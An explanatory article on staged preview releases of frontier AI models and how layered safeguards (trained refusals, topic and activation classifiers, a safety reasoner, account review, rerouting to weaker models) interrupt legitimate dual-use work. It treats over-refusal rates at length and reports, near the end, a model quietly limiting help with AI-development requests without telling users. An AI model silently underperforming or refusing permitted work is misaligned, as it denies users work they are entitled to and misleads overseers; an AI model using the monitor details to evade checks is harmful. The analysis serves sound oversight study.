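# Staged preview releases of frontier AI models as a test of safeguards on legitimate work

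## What a staged preview is and where the practice came from

A staged preview is a period in which an AI developer makes a new model available only to selected users, before releasing it to all paying customers or the general public. Developers run these previews for several reasons. One, which OpenAI stated openly in 2026, is to learn whether the measures that block misuse also interfere with ordinary permitted work.

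Suppose a security engineer with early access to a new model has found a flaw in her company's file-upload code that lets an oversized file overwrite memory. She asks the model to explain the flaw, write a short program that triggers it, and then write the patch. She needs the trigger program to check that the patch works, but an attacker trying to break into the same software would start from the same program. Halfway through the answer, the text stops. An automated detector has flagged the output, and a larger model is reading the conversation to decide whether to release the rest. The answer may resume after a delay, or she may get a refusal and have to write the patch by hand.

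The engineer is hypothetical, but OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) told early users to expect such interruptions. Some requests would be refused, others would be delayed by a review, and the safeguards might "occasionally intervene on legitimate work".

Safeguards are everything that stops or limits misuse: refusals trained into the model, classifiers (automated detectors that sort text into allowed and disallowed), monitors, account reviews and access rules. Any of them can let misuse through or stop work that the developer allows. A false refusal is a refusal or block of a request that the developer's own policy permits. If the policy forbids giving working attack code to anyone, the rule may be a bad one, but refusing an honest engineer's request for such code isn't a false refusal.

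For a given detector, reducing one of the two errors increases the other. Setting it to flag anything that looks remotely like an attack catches more attackers but also flags more engineers, while a looser setting flags fewer engineers but misses some attackers. Reducing both errors requires a better detector, or more context about who is asking and why. The conflict is worst in dual-use work, whose technical content can serve both defence and attack, or both research and harm. Examples include the trigger program and many laboratory methods in biology.

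A developer can look for misuse that its safeguards miss by paying people to attack the system. False refusals are harder to find that way because they appear when people bring real tasks, with all their unusual context. This is the basic case for giving some ordinary users early access.

### How it differs from other kinds of limited access

Red-teamers also get models early, but their job is to break the safeguards. Before the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours (in Nvidia A100 equivalents) on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that defeat the safeguards across many different prompts. It also brought in outside experts, who were to continue their attacks during the preview. Blocking a red-teamer normally counts as a success for the safeguard, so the logs of this work contain a good deal of evidence about missed misuse and very little about false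 refusals.

In a percentage rollout, a routine practice in software engineering, the developer switches a new version on for a small random share of accounts, such as one in a hundred, watches for faults, and raises the share until everyone has it. Randomly picked users resemble the whole user base, so a rate measured on them should roughly hold for everyone else. A staged preview uses hand-picked users instead. They tend to know they are testing something, and they can usually tell the developer in detail what went wrong, which randomly picked users rarely do.

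Finally, trusted access is a programme with no planned end that gives vetted users looser safeguards for defined kinds of work. For example, the Daybreak Blue tier of OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards fitted to authorised defensive security. According to *Cyber Safety*, in OpenAI's developer documentation, the company's automated systems could mistake a professional's security work for something worse and send the request to an older model, GPT-5.2, and trusted access let such people work without disruption. Trusted access fixes this problem for the people who are vetted, while a preview can help fix the safeguard itself for people who will never apply to any programme.

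These distinctions are less clear in real releases. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI collected feedback on real use cases from nearly 200 early-access partners and also had the model red-teamed for cybersecurity and biology.

The older term, "staged release", is broader. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts release methods into six levels, from fully closed to fully open, and puts gradual or staged release second. Under its definition, a developer releases a system in steps over a set time and, between steps, watches for malicious users and studies possible harms. The definition doesn't specify what grows from one step to the next. In the 2026 previews, more users get access to much the same model at each step, whereas the release that gave the practice its name involved successively larger models.

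### History: GPT-2, 2019

GPT-2 was a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), which is small by present standards. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, but withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, mass-produce abusive or faked social-media posts, and automate spam and phishing. It instead published a version with 117 million parameters, about 8% of the full size. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It also acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce the work, so it hoped at most to gain time.

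In May 2019 OpenAI released a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and named its approach "staged release". It defined this as releasing a family of models gradually, so that people could study each one and discuss its effects before the next came out. OpenAI also shared the larger versions with selected partners. It released a 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model in November, nine months after announcing it.

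The partners did research that OpenAI could use at each step of the release. OpenAI named four of them in August: Cornell University studied how readily people believe machine-written text, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied use by extremists, the University of Oregon tested for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detection. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported Cornell's credibility scores on a ten-point scale: 6.07 for the medium model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the largest. The largest model scored only slightly higher than the 774-million version, and OpenAI said this made it more inclined to finish the release. Middlebury had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

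That sentence is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat and that motivated people could build copies without waiting for a release. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. By November other developers had published larger models, and OpenAI completed its schedule partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release. The quiet nine months are equally consistent with caution having worked and with GPT-2 never having been very dangerous.

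Most later judgements lean towards the latter. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* calls the original concern overblown, and OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* now says the company treated GPT-2 with outsized caution relative to its apparent power. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that the engineer Chip Huyen said in 2019 that staging GPT-2's release did little good because others could so easily replicate the work, but that it might set a precedent.

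OpenAI's 2019 work on detecting GPT-2's output anticipated the later problem. In August it wrote that a detector in real use would need very few false positives and an accuracy of perhaps 99.9% to 99.99%, while the methods of the time reached the low to mid 90s. OpenAI's own detector caught the full model's text about 95% of the time, which the company judged too low for the tool to work alone. A detector that is wrong one time in twenty flags many innocent people when most of the text it checks is legitimate. The same is true of a detector that screens what passes between a model and its users.

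### History: private betas and research previews, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-3, through an API rather than as a series of increasingly large files. An API is a service through which customers send text to a model that stays on the developer's own computers. OpenAI opened it on 11 June 2020 to approved customers only. OpenAI (2020) explained that it was starting with a private beta because it could not anticipate all the consequences of the technology. It also preferred an API because a developer can adjust access if a use turns out to be harmful, which it cannot do once people have downloaded the model. Applications built on GPT-3 had to pass a review before going live. The waiting list lasted until November 2021, when developers in supported countries could sign up directly, as AIwire reported in *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021).

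OpenAI learned from early users how people would misuse GPT-3. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of people who tried to misuse the model, often in ways it had not foreseen or had not expected to be so common. OpenAI had prepared for political disinformation, but it also encountered spam for dubious medical products and role-played racist fantasies.

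According to a footnote in the same post, OpenAI had capped the length of GPT-3's answers because earlier influence operations had relied on people writing long misleading articles. It then ran a pilot study of long-form writing and found that the cap had little effect on policy violations. The cap had restricted everyone who wanted a long text while providing almost no protection, and OpenAI learned this only through a trial with real use. The post named minimising "excessive friction" as one of several aims, but when OpenAI explained why it had ended the waiting list, it cited its growing confidence in catching misuse and did not mention friction.

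OpenAI released DALL·E 2, an image generator, to a limited number of trusted users in April 2022 as a "research preview". A month later Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, reported that these users had made over 3 million images and that OpenAI had improved its text filters, tuned its automated detection and would now admit up to 1,000 people a week from the waiting list. The system had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags as violations. Both percentages are needed to judge the system's errors, because most flags were mistaken but they affected fewer than 50 in every 100,000 of these images. Neither percentage covers prompts that the text filter wrongly rejected, since those prompts produced no image to flag.

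By July 2022 OpenAI was describing two aims for the filters, saying it had made them more accurate at blocking violations "while still allowing creative expression". In November it launched ChatGPT, also as a research preview, but anyone could sign up, so it was not a staged preview in the sense used for the 2026 releases. OpenAI (2022) asked ChatGPT's users to report both false positives and false negatives from the content filter, but this request did not lead to a published rate for either.

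Researchers outside the companies had meanwhile warned, in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), that a staged release may not reveal every use of a model. They proposed that a neutral third party choose the early users, partly because people whose access depends on the developer may hesitate to publish unflattering results.

After GPT-2, limited or closed access to language models became more common, according to Solaiman's survey of releases up to 2022, but releasing a model in growing sizes did not catch on. The Decoder's history concludes that gradual release never caught on and that the industry chose to secure its models and then ship them, which is true of release in growing sizes. With limited access, developers control who can use a model and on what terms, and this control makes false refusals possible.

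### From the model to the safeguards around it

In 2019, people downloaded GPT-2 and ran it on their own machines, so OpenAI had no filters that could block their work. OpenAI could only choose whether to publish the model, and it could not take the model back afterwards. With the API, OpenAI could tighten or loosen its filters from day to day, which meant it could also make them too strict.

The question of whether a model is too dangerous to publish, previously asked about GPT-2, has returned with more evidence for concern. In 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Understanding AI calls it the first major language model since GPT-2 whose general release was delayed by fear of disruption to society, though this is true only if GPT-3's private beta is excluded. Anthropic also planned to refine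 its safeguards on a less risky model before making models of this class broadly available.

OpenAI wrote that it wanted to learn from the GPT-5.6 preview whether safeguards constrain misuse and also, a newer question, whether legitimate users "can still complete normal work reliably and efficiently". The word "efficiently" extends the question to users who get an answer, but late. OpenAI also argued in the GPT-5.6 system card, its published report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards, that broad access itself has safety benefits. Its testing suggested that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, which gives defenders a chance to repair their systems first. If that is right, a false refusal in security work can leave a flaw open that someone was trying to fix, so over-blocking can also reduce safety. This argument relies on OpenAI's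 own tests, and it could fail for a later model that is better at attack.

Even after wide release, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a documentation page that already covers the later GPT-6 Cyber, still tells developers that the systems are "being calibrated" and may occasionally flag legitimate research or defensive work. It says that no more than "a small portion" of traffic is affected.

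## Why developers run limited previews, and who is admitted

OpenAI gave two reasons for limiting access to GPT-5.6 when it announced the preview on 26 June 2026. It wanted to learn whether the safeguards got in the way of normal work, and the US government had asked it to start with a small group. These reasons are compatible, because the government's request could be the immediate cause of the limit while OpenAI also meant to use the preview to test the safeguards.

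Developers said they also ran the 2026 previews to limit the damage a model could do while its safeguards were unproven, and to let defenders fix software flaws before attackers had similar tools. Most previews had several purposes, which call for different designs. A developer that wants to measure false refusals needs many ordinary users working under the safeguards it plans for the public, but to help defenders it picks security teams and loosens the safeguards for them.

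### Measuring interference with normal work

OpenAI said feedback from the GPT-5.6 preview would help it reduce unnecessary blocks and delays, improve how the safeguards interpret context, and make the model smoother to use before wider release. No other developer stated this aim as clearly for a 2026 preview.

OpenAI had good reason to ask, because more customers were about to encounter these safeguards. GPT-5.6 came in three sizes, Sol, Terra and Luna, and even Luna, the cheapest, had protections against biological and cyber misuse. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, pointed out that engineers who run high-volume services on cheap models might now face refusals, pauses or account reviews while checking their own code for flaws or verifying chemistry results.

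Google gave a vaguer version of the same reason for Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026), Google was still adjusting the model's guardrails with feedback from early testers. BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* reports that Google was using the feedback to strengthen them. Strengthening suggests catching more misuse, while adjusting could include loosening guardrails that block legitimate work. Neither article reports that Google promised fewer false refusals.

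The nearly 200 early-access partners for GPT-5.5 are harder to classify. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) doesn't link their feedback to the safeguards, so they may have been doing ordinary product testing.

### Limiting exposure while safeguards are unproven

Admitting only a small group limits harm because there are fewer accounts to steal or misuse. The developer also knows who owns each account and can close any of them quickly if someone finds a way around the safeguards.

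OpenAI made a precautionary argument of this kind for GPT-5.6. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit (working attack code), but didn't build a complete attack on its own. OpenAI cautioned that such tests can't cover every way of combining a model with other tools. It gave that uncertainty and the jump in the model's abilities as its reasons for stronger safeguards and a phased release. OpenAI therefore had its own reasons for some kind of phasing, but they don't explain why it admitted so few organisations.

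Anthropic's stated reason for limiting access to Claude Mythos Preview was that it lacked adequate safeguards. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, it said it had no plan to make the model generally available and still needed to develop ways to detect and block its most dangerous outputs. Two months later, the company wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards robust enough for general access to models of this class. It called making them both strong and precise enough "a major challenge". Precision protects legitimate users, but Anthropic couldn't use the Mythos preview to measure how much the safeguards would hinder legitimate work because it hadn't finished them.

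OpenAI took a different route with GPT-6 Astra, planning to release the model broadly but restrict advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of alpha testers. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, the company rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which grades dangerous capabilities. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it eventually wanted, and said it would keep calibrating them. Under this plan, ordinary customers encounter the safeguards at the public launch, and most of the evidence about friction comes from them rather than from the alpha testers.

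### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a programme that gave Mythos Preview to companies and organisations that maintain critical software. The argument for it is that models can now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that other developers will soon have models as capable, which they may release without adequate safeguards. In June, Anthropic estimated that this was 6 to 12 months away. If defenders repair their software before then, attackers will have fewer flaws to exploit.

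Decent evidence supports the first step. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and the maintainers have fixed it. Anthropic says the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June. But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it, and Anthropic said the bottleneck had become verifying, disclosing and patching what the models find. The number of flaws found therefore overstates how much of the head start defenders have used.

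Google followed the same reasoning on 2 September when it launched the Fairwind Program, which gives governments and trusted partners its most advanced cyber tools (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists healthcare providers and telecommunications companies among the defenders it favours. Google released its Argon model to Fairwind partners first. It reported that Argon had found a critical flaw that exposed sensitive personal data in software used by hospitals worldwide, and that earlier frontier models had missed it. Help Net Security noted that Google did not name the software or say whether anyone had patched the flaw.

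The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* called OpenAI's similar case for giving defenders a head start with its cyber models reasonable but unfalsifiable, because nobody can prove that the head start ended at the right time. A preview meant to measure friction can end once the developer has enough data, but one meant to protect defenders has no such stopping point and may become permanent.

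### Government involvement

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created a framework for vetting the security risks of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before public release. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that the order described participation as voluntary and that officials had not yet fully developed the framework. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft were giving the government early access before the order, and Meta was the only holdout, according to a New York Times report cited in Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*.

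Participation soon looked less voluntary. The same month, days after unveiling Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic took both models offline to comply with a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about GPT-5.6 on 24 June, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). OpenAI announced the limited preview two days later. It had just seen a competitor withdraw its models because of a government directive, but it didn't cite this as a reason for agreeing.

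Accounts differ on who chose the participants. OpenAI described a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that it just sent officials a list. O'Brien reported that only customers approved by the administration would get access, which implies that officials could reject names. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reported that there were around 20 organisations and that OpenAI did not disclose their names or types. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the group included, for example, a biology laboratory or a small software firm.

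The government's request probably also weakened the preview as a test. Two months earlier, OpenAI had used about ten times as many partners for GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.6 group worked only through the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so it didn't include people using ChatGPT. OpenAI may sincerely have intended to study normal work, but the need to satisfy officials shaped the group it could study.

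Google also took part in the government's voluntary process with Argon, but the reports describe the phased release as Google's own plan. Anthropic announced the limits on Mythos Preview in April, before the executive order, and presented them as its own decision, although it had been discussing the model's abilities with US officials.

### The 2026 previews compared

The five cases differ most in whom the developer admitted and in how the preview ended.

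| Preview | Dates in 2026 | Users | Products covered | Stated purpose | Participants' safeguards | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | From 7 April | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more from June, mostly maintainers of critical software | One model, through Anthropic's API and three cloud services | Head start for defenders; limited exposure | Safeguards for general release not yet developed | No wide release; members moved to a trusted-access tier, announced 6 October |
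| GPT-5.5 early access | Before 23 April | Nearly 200 partners, kinds not specified | GPT-5.5 | Feedback on real use cases | Not specified | Release in April |
| GPT-5.6 preview | 26 June to 9 July | About 20 unnamed organisations | Sol, Terra and Luna, through the API and Codex | Test of safeguards on misuse and normal work (immediate cause: government request) | Blocking safeguards active; relaxed versions also offered | Wide release |
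| GPT-6 Astra cyber alpha | From Astra's launch in September | A small group of testers, number not published | Astra's advanced cybersecurity capabilities | Limited exposure; support for defenders | Probably looser for cyber work | Expansion planned through Daybreak Blue; no end date announced |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September to 13 October | Vetted defenders, number not published | Argon, through the Fairwind Program | Phased release; head start; feedback on guardrails | No cyber guardrails for vetted defenders | Opened to paying developers, businesses and subscribers |

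The GPT-5.6 and Argon previews each lasted 13 days. Google gave no date for broad access when it announced Argon, but on 13 October *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reported that this covered paid API customers and subscribers to Google's AI Pro and Ultra plans, while free users still had to wait. The article repeats Google's claims about the model's usefulness, such as a rise of more than 35% in code submitted by AI agents inside the company, but does not describe how testers' feedback changed the guardrails.

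The size of Argon's preview is also unclear. Inc. Russia reported that the Fairwind programme had more than 650 partners, but Google gave Argon to only some of them. Thousands of Google employees were using the model too.

The Mythos preview did not lead to a wide release of the model. On 6 October, Anthropic announced an expanded Cyber Verification Program, which gives qualifying security professionals advanced cyber capabilities with fewer blocking classifiers. Anthropic also moved Glasswing's members into one of the program's three tiers, which turned the preview into a form of trusted access.

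OpenAI restricted its next cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, from the start. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI released it on 5 November to a small number of approved customers, out of concern that it could greatly strengthen cyberattacks in the wrong hands. These were customers of Daybreak Red, the Daybreak tier for authorised offensive testing. NDTV reported in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* that OpenAI planned to admit all approved Daybreak Red customers over the following weeks. This is also a staged release, but every stage takes place inside trusted access, so OpenAI can't learn much from it about friction for the public.

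### Public safeguards or looser ones

The most important choice for learning about false refusals is whether preview participants get the safeguards planned for the public. An engineer might need a program that triggers a bug so she can check her patch. If her preview version has no cyber guardrails, her request succeeds and the logs show a satisfied user. An engineer using the public version might send the same request a month later and be refused, and nothing in the preview would have predicted that.

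A preview with looser safeguards still lets the developer see what legitimate dual-use work looks like and later check whether its public safeguards would have flagged that work. But it can't directly show how often those safeguards interrupt people, how long the delays last, or whether users give up.

Mixing the two kinds of access in one preview can also make the false refusal rate look lower than it is. Suppose participants send 10,000 legitimate security requests, and the public safeguards would wrongly stop 2% of them, or 200. If 8,000 of the requests come from accounts without those safeguards, only the other 2,000 can trigger a false refusal, so the developer sees about 40. Dividing those 40 by all 10,000 requests gives 0.4%, a fifth of the true rate. Counting the two groups separately corrects this error, but the measured rate may still be too low because the users with looser access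 are likely to do the most dual-use work, where false refusals are most common.

This may have been a problem for GPT-5.6. OpenAI warned preview users about blocks and delays, so the safeguards were active for at least some of them. But according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, the approved organisations could also get versions with relaxed safeguards. OpenAI has not published how many used each version.

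Argon's preview loosened access further. Google gave the vetted defenders and its own internal teams a version without cyber guardrails, and relied on other controls. Google DeepMind runs background checks on organisations that apply to Fairwind, restricts use to internal security teams, and requires the organisations to track what their employees do. It permits dual-use tasks such as reverse engineering and malware analysis only for defence or academic research. These rules may prevent misuse, but feedback from people working under them is almost no evidence of whether Argon's cyber guardrails stop legitimate work. Useful feedback on that had to come from other testers, and Google hasn't said how many there were.

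OpenAI hasn't specified the settings for Astra's alpha testers. It admitted them to do work that the general version restricts, so the safeguards on that work were presumably looser for them.

Loosening safeguards can have little effect if it removes only one layer of them. The Next Web reported results from an internal OpenAI measure of how often a model completes advanced security requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. With standard safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them. It completed 2.0% through Daybreak Blue, which removes the cyber guardrails around the model. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI trained to refuse fewer such requests, completed 95.0%.

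On this measure, removing the outer guardrails made almost no difference, probably because Sol's own training still led it to refuse. The test covers only the most sensitive requests, so Daybreak Blue may help much more with everyday defensive work. A developer reading its preview logs needs to know which layers of safeguards applied to each participant, or it may blame a classifier for a refusal that came from the model.

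### Objections to limited previews

Critics of limited access mostly object that it is unequal. When the government restricted Fable 5, around 100 security researchers signed an open letter arguing that the ban took the best models from defenders without removing any real risk. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said he had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon and found no risks that other publicly available models didn't already pose. Both complaints were about a government ban, but the argument also applies to developers' previews. If attackers can get something nearly as good elsewhere, restricting a model mainly holds back people who follow the rules.

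By November, some researchers felt that the limits on OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme left them at a disadvantage, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Attackers can download open-weight models, which anyone can run on their own computers, and strip out the guardrails.

The choice of participants also favours large firms. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners of Glasswing, and according to Axios reporting cited by The Next Web, they are also among the companies that can build OpenAI's Daybreak models into their products. A smaller security company has to compete with them without the same tools.

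Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would also prevent some legitimate defensive work. Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher, replied that without the safeguards the same capabilities could make attackers more effective. Anthropic says it started where an attack would do the most harm. For most of the organisations it added in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This second group also included industries largely missing from the first, such as power, water and healthcare. But the roughly 200 organisations admitted are a very small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic expects will eventually need such tools.

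It is also reasonable to suspect that developers run limited previews partly for publicity. A developer that calls its model too dangerous for general release is advertising how capable it is, and limited access makes the claim hard to check. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* found little independent confirmation of OpenAI's results, though two outside organisations, METR and SecureBio, tested the model. Inc. Russia relayed a Bloomberg report that employees with access to Argon doubted its coding ability despite its high benchmark scores.

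Good evidence supports the claim that these models can find serious flaws. Google fixed two flaws that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. For flaws that maintainers hadn't yet patched, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that let others confirm later that it already had the details. But this evidence doesn't show that a limited release was the right response. If Anthropic's warnings were mainly publicity, they also hurt the company. Officials grew more concerned after the warnings, and O'Brien reported that some of Trump's allies blamed Anthropic for the heavier government scrutiny.

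Letting officials choose customers raises concerns about fairness and competition. A rejected company has nothing to appeal against when the list is unpublished, and approved companies get a better model before their competitors do. OpenAI shared some of this concern, writing that it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, developers, businesses, defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the arrangement as a short-term step and the surest path to broad release, while working with the administration on a repeatable process for future models.

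OpenAI has a financial interest in what it says about the preview, since it loses sales for as long as a preview lasts. The short duration supports its claim that the step was temporary. It is less reassuring about the next model, because even in a voluntary process a developer doesn't know what will happen if it declines to take part.

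## How safeguards refuse, pause or reroute a legitimate request

A request to GPT-5.6 passes through several safeguards, and each can interfere with a permitted request. For example, an engineer may want a short program that triggers a known flaw in her company's file-upload code so that she can test her patch. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's policy allows debugging, security education and human-led searches for flaws. It prohibits advanced malware and some dual-use work that could do serious damage, such as long-running vulnerability research by an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps) and chains of exploits against other people's live systems. The policy permits the engineer's request because she is directing the work herself, on her own company's code.

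It is close to the limit, though. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often its models complete a proof-of-concept exploit, a program showing that an attacker could really use a flaw. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 5% of these tasks with standard safeguards and 90% with Daybreak Blue's looser safeguards. A program that only crashes the software is a milder request, and these results don't show how often it would succeed.

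### Refusals trained into the model

OpenAI trains GPT-5.6 to refuse prohibited requests, so the model itself is the first safeguard. When an engineer asks for a program, the model answers with either the program or a refusal, based on the conversation, including any code she has pasted in.

The model can wrongly refuse someone testing their own software because attackers claim to be doing the same. OpenAI trains the model to refuse people who disguise their intent, so an honest explanation is less useful than it would be to a colleague. Training, like tuning a detector, also involves a trade-off between refusing harmless requests and answering dangerous ones unsafely. GPT-5.6 Sol refused fewer harmless biology requests than GPT-5.5, but its answers to dangerous ones were slightly less safe. The opposite happened with Astra, which refused more harmless requests but answered dangerous ones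 more safely.

OpenAI trains the biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two don't share weaknesses. This helps against misuse, because one safeguard may catch what another misses. But the safeguards will also make different mistakes about legitimate requests, which have to get past all of them.

### Classifiers that flag and pause

A fast topic classifier checks whether the messages in every conversation concern biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, without judging whether they are harmful. Sol and Terra have two kinds of topic classifier, and a flag from either sends the content to a slower model for review. The user sees nothing at this point.

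The topic classifier correctly flags the engineer's conversation, which is about cybersecurity. It would be a mistake to flag, for example, a game designer's question about how players might exploit a rule. That mistake might delay the designer's answer, but the topic classifier can't block it.

Sol and Terra also have activation classifiers, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6 for higher-risk uses. As a language model generates each word, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. An activation classifier is trained to recognise patterns in these numbers that suggest harmful output is coming. When it finds one, the system stops sending text to the user until the slower model has reviewed the conversation.

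The engineer sees the answer stop partway through. During the preview, Codex displayed the notice "This request requires additional safety checks, which can take extra time." Over the API, the response could simply take longer. An activation classifier might wrongly flag her request because the text of the trigger program is much the same whoever asks for it. Her stated purpose is part of the conversation and may affect the activations, but attackers can state the same purpose.

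Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each. A setting that rarely interrupts legitimate work on Sol may therefore interrupt it more often on Terra.

### The safety reasoner, and why there are two tiers

The slower model, called the safety reasoner, receives the flagged conversation and decides which category in OpenAI's list of threats the response falls into, if any. OpenAI compares it to gpt-oss-safeguard, its openly available model for checking text against a written policy. If the category is high-risk, the system blocks the response and the engineer sees the message "This content can't be shown". Otherwise the text resumes, and she gets the rest of her answer after a delay.

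A block at this stage can surprise users because GPT-5.6 has already started to answer. OpenAI deliberately uses the safety reasoner to restrict more than the model's own training does. For users outside trusted access, the reasoner also blocks work such as chained exploit development and, in biology, help with troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment. Blocking a virologist who has a properly run laboratory but no trusted access therefore wouldn't be a false refusal.

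The engineer's request is wrongly refused if the safety reasoner misclassifies her trigger program as a step towards a full attack. The best evidence against that classification is who owns the code and whether her employer approved the test, but most of that evidence is outside the conversation. OpenAI advised preview users whose permitted requests were blocked to focus on the defensive outcome and leave out exploit details that weren't needed for it. That could help someone who only wants the flaw explained, but the engineer can't test her patch without the trigger program.

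A fast topic classifier reads all the traffic, and a slower model, the safety reasoner, reads only the messages that have been flagged. The safety reasoner could read everything without a classifier, but that would be slow and take much more compute. Suppose users send a million messages and the classifier flags 20,000, of which 19,500 are legitimate. The safety reasoner then reads only 2% of the traffic. If it wrongly blocks 2% of the legitimate messages it reads, 390 of them get no answer and the other 19,110 get one after a delay.

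These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how differently the two tiers affect legitimate work. A false alarm from the classifiers delays a message, while one from the safety reasoner blocks it. Because the safety reasoner can only catch misuse that the classifiers send it, a developer has good reason to make the classifiers very sensitive and accept more delays. In this example, counting only refusals would miss 98% of the affected legitimate messages.

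OpenAI pauses the text only in higher-risk cases, so not every flag causes a noticeable wait. Luna has the same two tiers but no activation classifiers, and its users didn't get the notice about an additional check.

### Account-level review

Flags also count against the user's account. When an account reaches a threshold, OpenAI may review it more deeply with automated systems and sometimes human reviewers. It can then add monitoring, apply stricter blocking, suggest that the user apply for trusted access, restrict the most sensitive capabilities, or suspend or ban the account.

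OpenAI argues that looking beyond one conversation helps distinguish persistent attackers from security professionals, who often discuss the same techniques. This is plausible, but a professional also triggers many more flags than an ordinary user. During the preview, if the automated systems had flagged many of an account's recent requests as risky, that could trigger checks on every request the account sent to Sol or Terra, whatever the subject. If the engineer had spent Monday reproducing bugs, these checks might have delayed her request for help with a spreadsheet on Tuesday.

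Those checks were temporary, but OpenAI gave no fixed duration, and new flags extended them. Users could report a mistaken block with a thumbs-down button, but this didn't immediately lift the checks. By 31 July, the help article, now titled *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, no longer mentioned checks on every request.

If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may cut off an API customer's access to the model for seven days, and a customer who needs it back sooner has to contact support. Companies that build products on the API can attach an identifier to each end user, which lets OpenAI restrict one person after human review and warnings. Without these identifiers, OpenAI may cut off the whole organisation because of one person's flagged requests, including colleagues who have never asked a security question.

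With Astra, account review also affects how the model responds. OpenAI trained a stricter refusal boundary that it can switch on for accounts it rates as higher risk. In cybersecurity, this boundary rules out most of the dual-use work that the standard policy allows. If a professional were wrongly rated as higher risk, the refusals they got would be correct under the stricter boundary, so reviewing each refusal separately wouldn't reveal the error. OpenAI acknowledges that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool" and offers trusted access as the remedy for defenders.

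### Answering with a weaker model

A developer can send a flagged request to a less capable model instead of blocking it, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, flagged requests about offensive cybersecurity may go to Opus 4.8, while those about biology and chemistry may go to Opus 5. The user sees a notice, and the answer carries the name of the model that wrote it. However, Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 limited its help with some AI-development requests without telling users. Anthropic said it would make this practice visible, according to Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

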